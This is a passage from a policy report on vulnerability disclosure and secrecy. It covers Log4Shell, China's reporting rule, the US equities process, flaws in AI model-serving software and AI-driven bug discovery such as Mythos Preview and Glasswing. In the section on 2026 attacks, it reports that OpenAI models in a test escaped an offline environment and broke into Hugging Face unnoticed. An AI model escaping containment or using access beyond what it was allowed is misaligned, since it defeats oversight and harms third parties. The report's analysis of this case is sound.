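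Attackers and researchers began looking for vulnerable machines within two hours of the flaw becoming public. Five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second. Apache had to fix further flaws in Log4j that month. On 17 December the federal government told civilian agencies to deal with the problem within two weeks. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on it, about 16 years of work for one person. Much of the effort went into finding Log4j, because nobody had a list of the products that contained it. An SBOM for each product would have helped. The board found fewer serious attacks than many experts had predicted, but it expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

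### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, so the ministry in effect learns of flaws while they are still exploitable. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the duty applies to any company doing business in China and covers flaws in the products it uses as well as those it makes. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it.

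The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats for six months, apparently because the company had not reported Log4Shell to it promptly. The penalty was mild, and the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says the sparse reporting leaves unclear which legal mechanism the ministry used. The review board found no public official explanation. It asked the Chinese government about the penalty and received a statement about Log4j that did not answer the question. Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code, but they rely on press coverage of the case, so the extent of the duty is uncertain.

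The Chinese Foreign Ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the regulations aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support giving details of flaws to product makers, including foreign ones. That reasonably describes part of the regulations, and Alibaba's engineer did tell the maker. According to CBS News, Robert Silvers, who chaired the review board, said the whole world had benefited from the engineer's report. The board worried that news of the penalty would discourage other Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to makers.

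The rule may also matter inside open-source projects. Cybersecurity Dive, in its report on Senator Cotton's letter, says that many contributors work for Chinese companies and that Chinese law could force them to tell Beijing about a flaw before they fix it. Reviewing their code would not protect against this, because they would not have to plant anything.

### Whether the reports reach the intelligence services

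Reports can reach the intelligence services partly because the regulations require the ministry to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and shares the contents with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another was Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that earlier reporting had linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

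Officially, the partners receive the data to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso show that an intelligence office has access to the reports, but not that it has used a particular flaw from them in an attack. They also note that Microsoft saw Chinese state hackers use more undisclosed vulnerabilities after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause. They caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

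The Ministry of State Security also receives flaws in a way that does not depend on the 48-hour rule. It runs a second national database, to which 151 security companies supply flaws. By Cary and Del Rosso's count, these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the ministry then evaluates the flaws for use in hacking. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) found that this database usually listed new flaws faster than its American counterpart. There were exceptions, and Cary and Del Rosso cite the research as evidence that the ministry delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers could use them.

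Later evidence is consistent with this. Insurance Journal reports that a researcher called the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, a likely "vulnerability feeder system" for a ministry, based on leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. In 2017, China stopped its security experts from travelling to foreign contests, and the head of one large security company said that flaws were strategic resources that should stay in the country. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) summarises another Atlantic Council report's argument that the United States must strengthen its own supply of exploits to remain competitive.

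### The head start in the Log4j case

Alibaba's engineer had discovered the flaw by 07:51 UTC on 24 November, when he emailed Apache. If Alibaba had used the full 48 hours, the ministry would have learned of it by 07:51 on 26 November. The public learned of it on 9 December, and the patch came a day later.

26 November to 9 December = 13 days before disclosure

26 November to 10 December = 14 days before the patch

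If Alibaba had told the ministry and Apache at the same time, these periods would have been 15 and 16 days. They would have been longer if the engineer had found the flaw some time before he reported it. But the ministry would have had only three days before anyone reading Apache's pull requests could see a fix.

The ministry seems not to have learned of the flaw before the public did. The Chinese government told the review board that Alibaba reported it on 13 December, four days after it became public, and Tech Newsday says that someone else had told the ministry on 9 December, the day it became public. The case therefore shows that the rule could give a government early knowledge of a flaw and that a company was apparently punished for not providing it, but it does not show that China used Log4Shell before anyone else.

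Thirteen days would have been enough to attack many targets, because Log4Shell was very easy to exploit. But the regulations do not seem to set a deadline for passing a report to other agencies, and Cary and Del Rosso say only that this happens at some point after the ministry receives it. The head start would be longer for most flaws, because Apache patched Log4Shell unusually fast. Security researchers commonly allow a software maker 90 days to produce a patch, which would leave the ministry 88 days ahead of the public.

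### How the United States decides what to disclose

The US government also finds flaws and keeps some of them secret. An agency that discovers one submits it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which a board from several departments decides whether to tell the software's maker. The board includes agencies that hack foreign targets and agencies that protect American networks. The Defense Department has a seat, and its National Security Agency (NSA) runs the secretariat.

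The board weighs how severe a flaw is and how many people it could harm. According to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the review takes up to five days, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. The written policy says disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

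Few numbers are public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten came from earlier years and had gone through the process again, which suggests that the government can hold a flaw for a year or more and then decide to disclose it. The report does not state how many of the 39 the makers have patched.

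The number of flaws the government keeps is classified. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in 2017 that it eventually disclosed more than 90% of those it found (The Washington Times, 2017). If that was still true in 2023, the government would have kept about three new flaws alongside the 29 new ones it disclosed. But the percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the kept flaws are, and Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that loopholes let the government withhold some flaws from the review altogether.

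### When one's own forces run the same library

Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces a statement in which Joyce argued for keeping some flaws secret. He said American agencies need them to spy on foreign governments and to identify hackers. No country is known to disclose every flaw it finds, and Joyce called doing so "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He also doubted that disclosure would do much to protect Americans, because other countries are probably using different flaws. *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, in Technology Decisions, reports similar reasoning from a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute. If an adversary does not know about a flaw, disclosing it lets the adversary repair its systems while keeping its own secret flaws for later.

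This argument is strongest when only the adversary uses the software, but both sides used Log4j. If an American agency had kept such a flaw secret, every American system with the library would have stayed open to anyone else who found it, and the people defending those systems would have had no warning.

The military might be able to quietly repair its own copies in a few especially sensitive systems and keep the flaw for use against others, but this would hardly work for a library that reaches thousands of systems as a transitive dependency. The military would have to tell the programmes and contractors that run the library, and each of them could leak the secret. An enemy who obtained a repaired copy could compare it with the public version and find the flaw. The Defense Department also advises its programmes against keeping private versions of open-source projects.

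Thieves can also steal what a government knows about a flaw. International Business Times notes that the NSA told Microsoft about one flaw only after discovering that somebody had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Criminals and foreign states later used that tool in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to publish a patch before these attacks, but many organisations had not installed it.

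Disclosure also carries risks, because attackers may exploit a flaw before users install the patch, as happened to some Log4j users. But defenders cannot respond to a flaw that is kept secret from them. The case for disclosure therefore looks much stronger for a library as common as Log4j than for a program that only a foreign army uses.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

How long can a government expect to keep a flaw to itself? If other people rediscover a fraction r of hidden flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw stays private for t years is

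(1 − r)^t

RAND examined more than 200 real exploits from a private collection. Within a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, according to Infowarrior's *Rand*. At that yearly rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance (0.943^5) of staying private for five years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw.

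*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a study led by Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier, gave a higher estimate, that independent researchers find 15 to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. The table's last column uses the length of time the Log4j flaw was in the public code.

| Share rediscovered each year | Private after 1 year | After 5 years | After 8 years and 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 61% |
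| 15% | 85% | 44% | 26% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 16% |

The two groups studied different kinds of flaw. Herr and Schneier's team used flaws reported to the makers of popular software such as web browsers, where many people search the same code for flaws to earn rewards. RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted to keep them secret and may have chosen ones that were hard to find. Herr and RAND's Lillian Ablon later presented their results together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, where they warned that the length of time studied can change the rate considerably.

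RAND's own figures on how long flaws last also suggest that 5.7% is too low for a newly found one. RAND found that a quarter of flaws did not survive 1.51 years, but a constant rate of 5.7% a year would eliminate only about 8% in that time. A rate of about 17% would fit better, and is within the range of the rival estimate. One likely explanation is that a stockpile contains mostly long-lived flaws, because the short-lived ones soon drop out. The average lifespan was 6.9 years, and a quarter of flaws lasted more than 9.5. Logan Brown, whose company sells exploits, disagreed with RAND in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In his experience, flaws last about a year on average and never more than three, which would make five years of secrecy practically impossible.

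All of these rates also miss rediscoveries that nobody publishes. If a Chinese or Russian service found the same flaw as an American agency and kept quiet, RAND would have counted the flaw as still private. The 75% is therefore the chance that a flaw remains unpublished for five years. The chance that no enemy knows of it must be lower, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much.

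The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, but rediscoveries sometimes come in clusters. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other. A new tool or a conference talk can send many researchers to the same code at once, so a flaw that has stayed hidden for years may suddenly be found. AI systems are now speeding up discovery too. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, thinks this could reduce governments' stocks of exploits, and Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the US process must change to cope.

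An agency with several flaws is even less likely to keep them all private. At RAND's rate, ten independent flaws have a 56% chance (0.943^10) of all staying private for one year. At an annual rate of 20%, the chance falls to 11%.

The same rates give a rough test for the review board. Suppose that a year's use of a flaw is worth B to the government, that an enemy's use of it against American systems would cost D, and that an enemy has a chance p of obtaining it that year. Keeping the flaw makes sense only if

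B > p × D

If p is 5.7%, disclosure becomes the better choice once the damage exceeds about 17 times the benefit. If p is 20%, the threshold is five times. Nobody can measure B and D precisely, and p should include theft and unpublished rediscovery as well as published rediscovery. But D clearly rises with the number of one's own systems that run the library, and for Log4j that number was enormous.

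### What a scanner cannot see

Log4Shell had been in Log4j's code since 2013, but on the morning of 9 December 2021 a scanner that looked up each component's name and version in the CVE catalogue would not have reported it in any copy. Two days later, the scanner could have reported it as a flaw of the highest severity in an unchanged copy.

Neither more frequent scanning nor a complete list of components would have helped, because a clean scan means only that no published flaw matches the product. An attacker who knows of an unpublished flaw would probably prefer to target organisations that rely on clean scans, because they have less reason to watch how their software behaves.

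Scanners can also miss flaws that are already public, because the catalogue has troubles of its own. The US government pays for it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and a non-profit company called MITRE runs it. In April 2025 CISA extended MITRE's contract less than a day before it would have expired. If the catalogue had stopped, researchers would still have found flaws, but scanners worldwide would have gradually fallen out of date. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill, after what it calls a contracting fiasco. Officials did not want Congress to be too specific, warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta,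 2026).

In 2026 the main difficulty has been the surging number of entries, and in September CISA published a plan to improve their quality. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical because the plan did not deal with software identifiers and CISA had not released the figures that would show whether quality was improving. Identifiers matter because a scanner may miss a flaw in the catalogue if the entry and the scanner's list of components call the library by different names.

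The National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product names to CVE entries, has had a backlog since 2024. Its operator, the standards agency NIST, asked the public in August 2026 how to modernise it (Edwards 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the whole system. In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of CISA's vulnerability response, was about to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

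Any delay in the CVE catalogue helps attackers, who don't need to wait for an entry. For Log4j, 11 days passed between the first public pull request and the CVE entry. If the entry had taken another week to appear in a form that scanners could use, attackers would have had an extra week to exploit a flaw that was already widely known. A defence programme that relied only on its scanner would have been among the last to learn of it.

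New arrangements are also changing who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI lets the project's maintainers decide whom to tell first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The US government has started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. If the clearinghouse collects flaws before patches exist, it will have to protect a list that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

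## Model-serving software: undisclosed flaws and the AI systems that find them

Log4Shell let outsiders run commands on a system by sending it a line of text. Much of the software that loads and serves AI models has a similar weakness, because it accepts files or messages in a format that can carry instructions as well as data.

### How a saved model can run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a string of bytes, which is called serialization. Turning the bytes back into objects is called deserialization. A simple format such as JSON stores only values, such as numbers, text and lists, but Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding each object, and these can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a pickle file that runs system commands as it loads.

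Python's documentation warns people not to open pickle files they don't trust, but developers still use the format because it can save almost any Python object in one line of code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, gathered 312,868 posts about security from discussions of AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face and analysed 753 of them by hand. Unsafe deserialization was among the most frequent problems. The total is an estimate, since a classifier picked out most of the posts and the researchers tested it on only 100. But reports increased far faster than CVEs, so scanners that rely on the CVE catalogue probably miss many of these problems.

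### PyTorch's safe loading mode

PyTorch offered a remedy, an option called "weights_only". According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, the option was meant to limit loading to simple types such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights). PyTorch treated this mode as safe on its security page. Security researcher Ji'an Zhou then showed that a specially made file could run commands even with the option on, according to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*.

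*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it in January 2025. PyTorch had introduced the safe mode in October 2022, so the mode was probably unsafe for about 27 months. The CVE entry appeared on 18 April 2025, 11 weeks after the fixed version, and scanners could not have reported the flaw during those weeks.

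Some users waited much longer for a fix. OSV (2025) also links to a notice that Debian's long-term support team issued in December 2025, more than seven months after the CVE entry. Defence programmes tend to prefer slow-moving distributions of this kind.

There is no public sign that anyone used the flaw in an attack. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) listed no public exploit a month after disclosure. But the drone-video detector's contractor could easily have been exposed. If its engineers had downloaded a trained network to adapt it to vehicles, a malicious file could have run commands on their training computer even if they had switched on the safe mode, as PyTorch advised.

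### ShadowMQ: copied code in model servers

A large language model often runs across several processes or computers, which have to exchange messages. Many servers send these through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If the connection requires no password, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs code, without having to persuade somebody to download a file.

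In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack. It then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | The project made a safer engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA added a check on the origin of messages in May 2025 |
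| Modular's Max Server | Modular replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published its findings |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings |

The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November 2025, 13 months after Meta's fix. Oligo doesn't say when each project first included the unsafe code, so the total time it went unnoticed is uncertain. The table shows that seven months passed between the first fix and the next two.

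Copying explains part of the spread. According to its opening comment, the vulnerable file in SGLang was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both projects. The evidence that the flaw began with Meta is weaker. The Hacker News calls Meta's code the root cause, but Oligo shows no copying from Meta to vLLM, and the two teams could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently.

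Copied code is harder to track than a dependency. If SGLang had installed vLLM as a package, an SBOM would have listed it, and a scanner could have matched it to vLLM's CVE. An SBOM lists a copied file only as part of SGLang, so the scanner doesn't warn SGLang's users about the vLLM flaw. Finding the flaw in SGLang requires comparing the code itself, as Oligo did.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working model servers, but reported no attacks through them. On a closed military network, the flaw would mainly help an attacker who already controlled one machine to reach the one with the model.

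### Ray: attacks through a disputed flaw

Attackers used a weakness in Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many computers. Ray accepts jobs, which are programs for the cluster to run, through an interface that did not require a password by default. Researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023, and it received a CVE with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, because it had designed Ray to run inside a trusted network.

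Oligo announced in March 2024 that attackers had been using the interface since September 2023, at least two months before the CVE appeared. It called the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers took over servers to mine cryptocurrency and could read the credentials stored on them. In November 2025 Oligo described a second wave and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

Anyscale's position was reasonable for users who read the instructions, but many evidently left Ray open to the internet. Because some scanners leave out CVEs that a project disputes, an administrator could also have seen a clean scan while strangers were running programs on the cluster. No published report on these attacks names a military victim.

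### Attacks on AI platforms in 2026

Companies that host AI models and tools became targets themselves in 2026. According to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026), OpenAI models in an internal test in July escaped from an offline environment and broke into Hugging Face with a previously unseen exploit. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or noticed for several days. InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that administrators' tokens helped the models get deeper into Hugging Face. The company now replaces such tokens much more often.

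In October, attackers targeted users of OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, for their keys to other companies' services, and caused financial losses. In November, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, said intruders had reached some customers' model weights, datasets and billing data. The Fireworks attack may have been unrelated to open-source code, but a contractor that trained a detector on a commercial platform could lose the detector's weights even if its own software had no flaws.

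### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US military has funded research into finding such flaws automatically. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge and announced the winners in August 2025. Each of the seven finalists built a system that searched code, proved that a flaw was real and wrote a patch, all without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source projects totalling about 54 million lines of code.

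Between them, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Each task cost about $152 on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The affected project's maintainers found one of the 18 at about the same time. Team Atlanta, a group led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won the first prize of $4 million.

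Because the flaws were planted, the contest is relevant to sabotage as well as to accidental flaws. However, 77% is the combined score of seven systems, so a project that ran only one would probably have found fewer flaws. The organisers also didn't try to write flaws that AI systems would miss, whereas a careful spy would.

### Mythos Preview

The number of unknown flaws found by AI grew very quickly after the contest. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, the numbers reported were in single or double digits. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500.

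On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used it on open-source code. They put a project in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies then worked on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed what vulnerabilities it might contain, ran the program to check and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported problem was real and important.

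The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Another discovery was a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library that the drone-video detector would probably contain because OpenCV commonly relies on it. The common H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg's decoder used a certain number to mean that part of a frame belonged to no slice yet, but a frame with vastly more slices than normal could contain a slice with that same number. The decoder would then write outside its allotted memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, and human reviewers and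 automated testing tools had missed it for 16 years.

Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to use this flaw to do more than crash the decoder. A driver passing under the drone couldn't trigger it, because the drone's encoder divides up the frames. An enemy would have to alter the video stream on its way to the ground. But crashing the decoder at a chosen moment would blind the analyst, which is one of the three aims the Defense Science Board listed.

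The larger change was in turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but built a working exploit for them only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it built a working exploit 181 times.

### How large was the jump?

Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound powerful, so an outside review is useful. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure the ability to build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

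Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, serious CVEs from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but companies had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. A startup called AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

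The rise in CVEs continued after the review. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious CVEs from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before the announcement. The count doesn't show whether better models or bigger budgets caused the increase, though the cause makes little difference to maintainers with many reports to handle.

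The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it could exploit systems with weak security. The test networks had no active defenders, so the results show little about how the model would do against a closely watched military network.

### Project Glasswing: more reports than repairs

About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic widened the programme in June. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged it with another scheme in October, creating three levels of access.

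Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table compares the figures from that update and from a dashboard entry for the same day with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November. Coopersmith (2026) shared the earlier dashboard entry with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

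| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

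These sums are higher than the number of unpatched flaws, because some reports are wrong or repeat a known flaw, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic's May average of two weeks from report to patch for serious flaws is too low, because it can include only patched flaws. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, based on entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reveals an entry's details only after a waiting period, which may explain why its dashboard shows nearly three times as many fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of both sets of figures, accepts part of the criticism but argues that another part rests on a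 misreading. It notes that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have used. The rest may be of little use to attackers, defenders may have fixed them first, or attackers may be using them without being detected.

### Are the reports any good?

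Maintainers were complaining about AI-written reports before Mythos Preview existed. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimated that only about 5% of the security reports his project had received that year described a real vulnerability, and that about a fifth were AI "slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each of these reports.

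Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that AI models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. In one academic test, models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

Stenberg's recent experience has been less favourable. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November and assessed 34. Of those, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. VulnCheck says the other nine were still awaiting a verdict.

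The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's 94.2% covers findings that security firms have examined, including real bugs that were already reported or that the maintainer won't consider worth fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. New flaws are also unusually hard to find in curl. Even so, six confirmed flaws out of 34 is about 18%, well above the 5% of 2025. The reports have improved, but most of the work for curl's maintainers is still ruling out reports that don't hold up.

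Since October, projects have been able to request scans from Anthropic and sort the results themselves. Maintainers get the findings sooner this way, but they have to do the checking that the security firms had done.

### October 2026: two teams and the same PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) reports that the security companies Calif and Wiz, both using AI models, separately found the same two critical flaws in it. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). PHP's developers planned a coordinated release, but news of the flaws leaked, so they brought the patch forward by a day, to 21 October. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws when it came out.

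A 2024 audit had already found one of the two PHP flaws, but the PHP Foundation set it aside because other problems were more urgent, its developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to exploit it. The missing step was building the exploit, which is where Epoch AI saw the real jump in AI capability. Other projects may need to re-examine old bugs that they assumed were harmless. Some critics say the danger of the PHP flaws was overstated, because AI-written exploits can depend on unrealistic assumptions about the server.

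Many organisations run their own copy of GitLab to store code and operate build pipelines, so an intruder could use it to hijack a release. In September, attackers began exploiting a GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). In October, GitLab fixed another flaw, which had the maximum severity score and affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*). *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) notes that people had begun to call the month "Black October" and that incident responders were under strain.

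### Who gains?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run. People worried that attackers would use fuzzers, which are automated testing tools, to find flaws when the tools first appeared. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now used mainly for defence, because developers can run them on every change before release. AI models could likewise remove flaws before anyone outside the project sees the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In October Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, and some of these findings led to fixes in OpenSSH (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*).

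Mozilla, however, has paid staff who can change their own code and send updates directly to users. Anthropic reported a similar advantage for companies, which used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. A volunteer who maintains a small library has no such staff and cannot make other people install a new version.

An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, and each patch can help attackers find one. Silcock argues that AI models can now find the security fix among a new release's changes and derive an exploit from it so quickly that defenders should assume an exploit exists from the day a patch is announced. The magazine that published Poireault's report summarised research by Moody's, the credit-rating company, in the headline "Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch". If attackers need a day to build an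 exploit and users need three months to install the patch, releasing it publicly makes those users less safe for most of that time.

Military systems are likely to be among those slow to update. A programme may have to test a new version of PyTorch with the detector, get approval for the change and carry the update by hand to an isolated network. No public figures seem to show how long this takes for AI systems. Isolation offsets only part of the risk from the delay, since the contractor's development machines are usually online.

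AI can also write patches, as DARPA's contest showed, which may eventually shorten the queue. A maintainer still has to review each patch, and a project that hurriedly accepts hundreds of AI-written security fixes would make it easier for a hostile contributor to hide a flaw among them. This is conjecture, though the researchers in the Minnesota experiment did disguise flaws as small repairs.

AI tools that find software flaws currently seem to favour defenders who control their own code and can update it within days, but to favour attackers when the target depends on overworked volunteers and a slow approval process, as a typical military AI programme does. Such a programme could improve its position by using the same tools to scan the libraries it depends on and paying for the repairs. Open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, according to Perrigo,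 so a hostile state could scan for flaws without any company's permission.

### Secrecy when rediscovery is faster

The estimates of how long a government can keep a flaw secret date from 2017, before AI could find flaws in bulk. In the PHP case, two teams using similar tools on the same code found the same flaws, which suggests that rediscovery is now faster. In June, VulnCheck wrote that it expected other researchers to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog while the reports were pending, and it worried that adversaries would too.

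Anthropic's ledger offers a rough number. By VulnCheck's count, 1,654 of its 7,349 entries are duplicates, or about 22.5%. If all of these were rediscoveries by outsiders within about six months, the yearly rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.225)² ≈ 40%

That reading is generous, because some duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice. The number of duplicates also rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, which looks more like a batch of corrections than new discoveries. The 40% is therefore an assumption for trying out the formula from the Log4j case, (1 − r)^t, and the 60% in the last row is a more extreme assumption.

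| Share rediscovered each year | One flaw still private after 1 year | After 5 years | Ten flaws all private after 1 year | Time until half are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | 56% | 11.8 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
| 40% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 16 months |
| 60% | 40% | 1% | 0.01% | 9 months |

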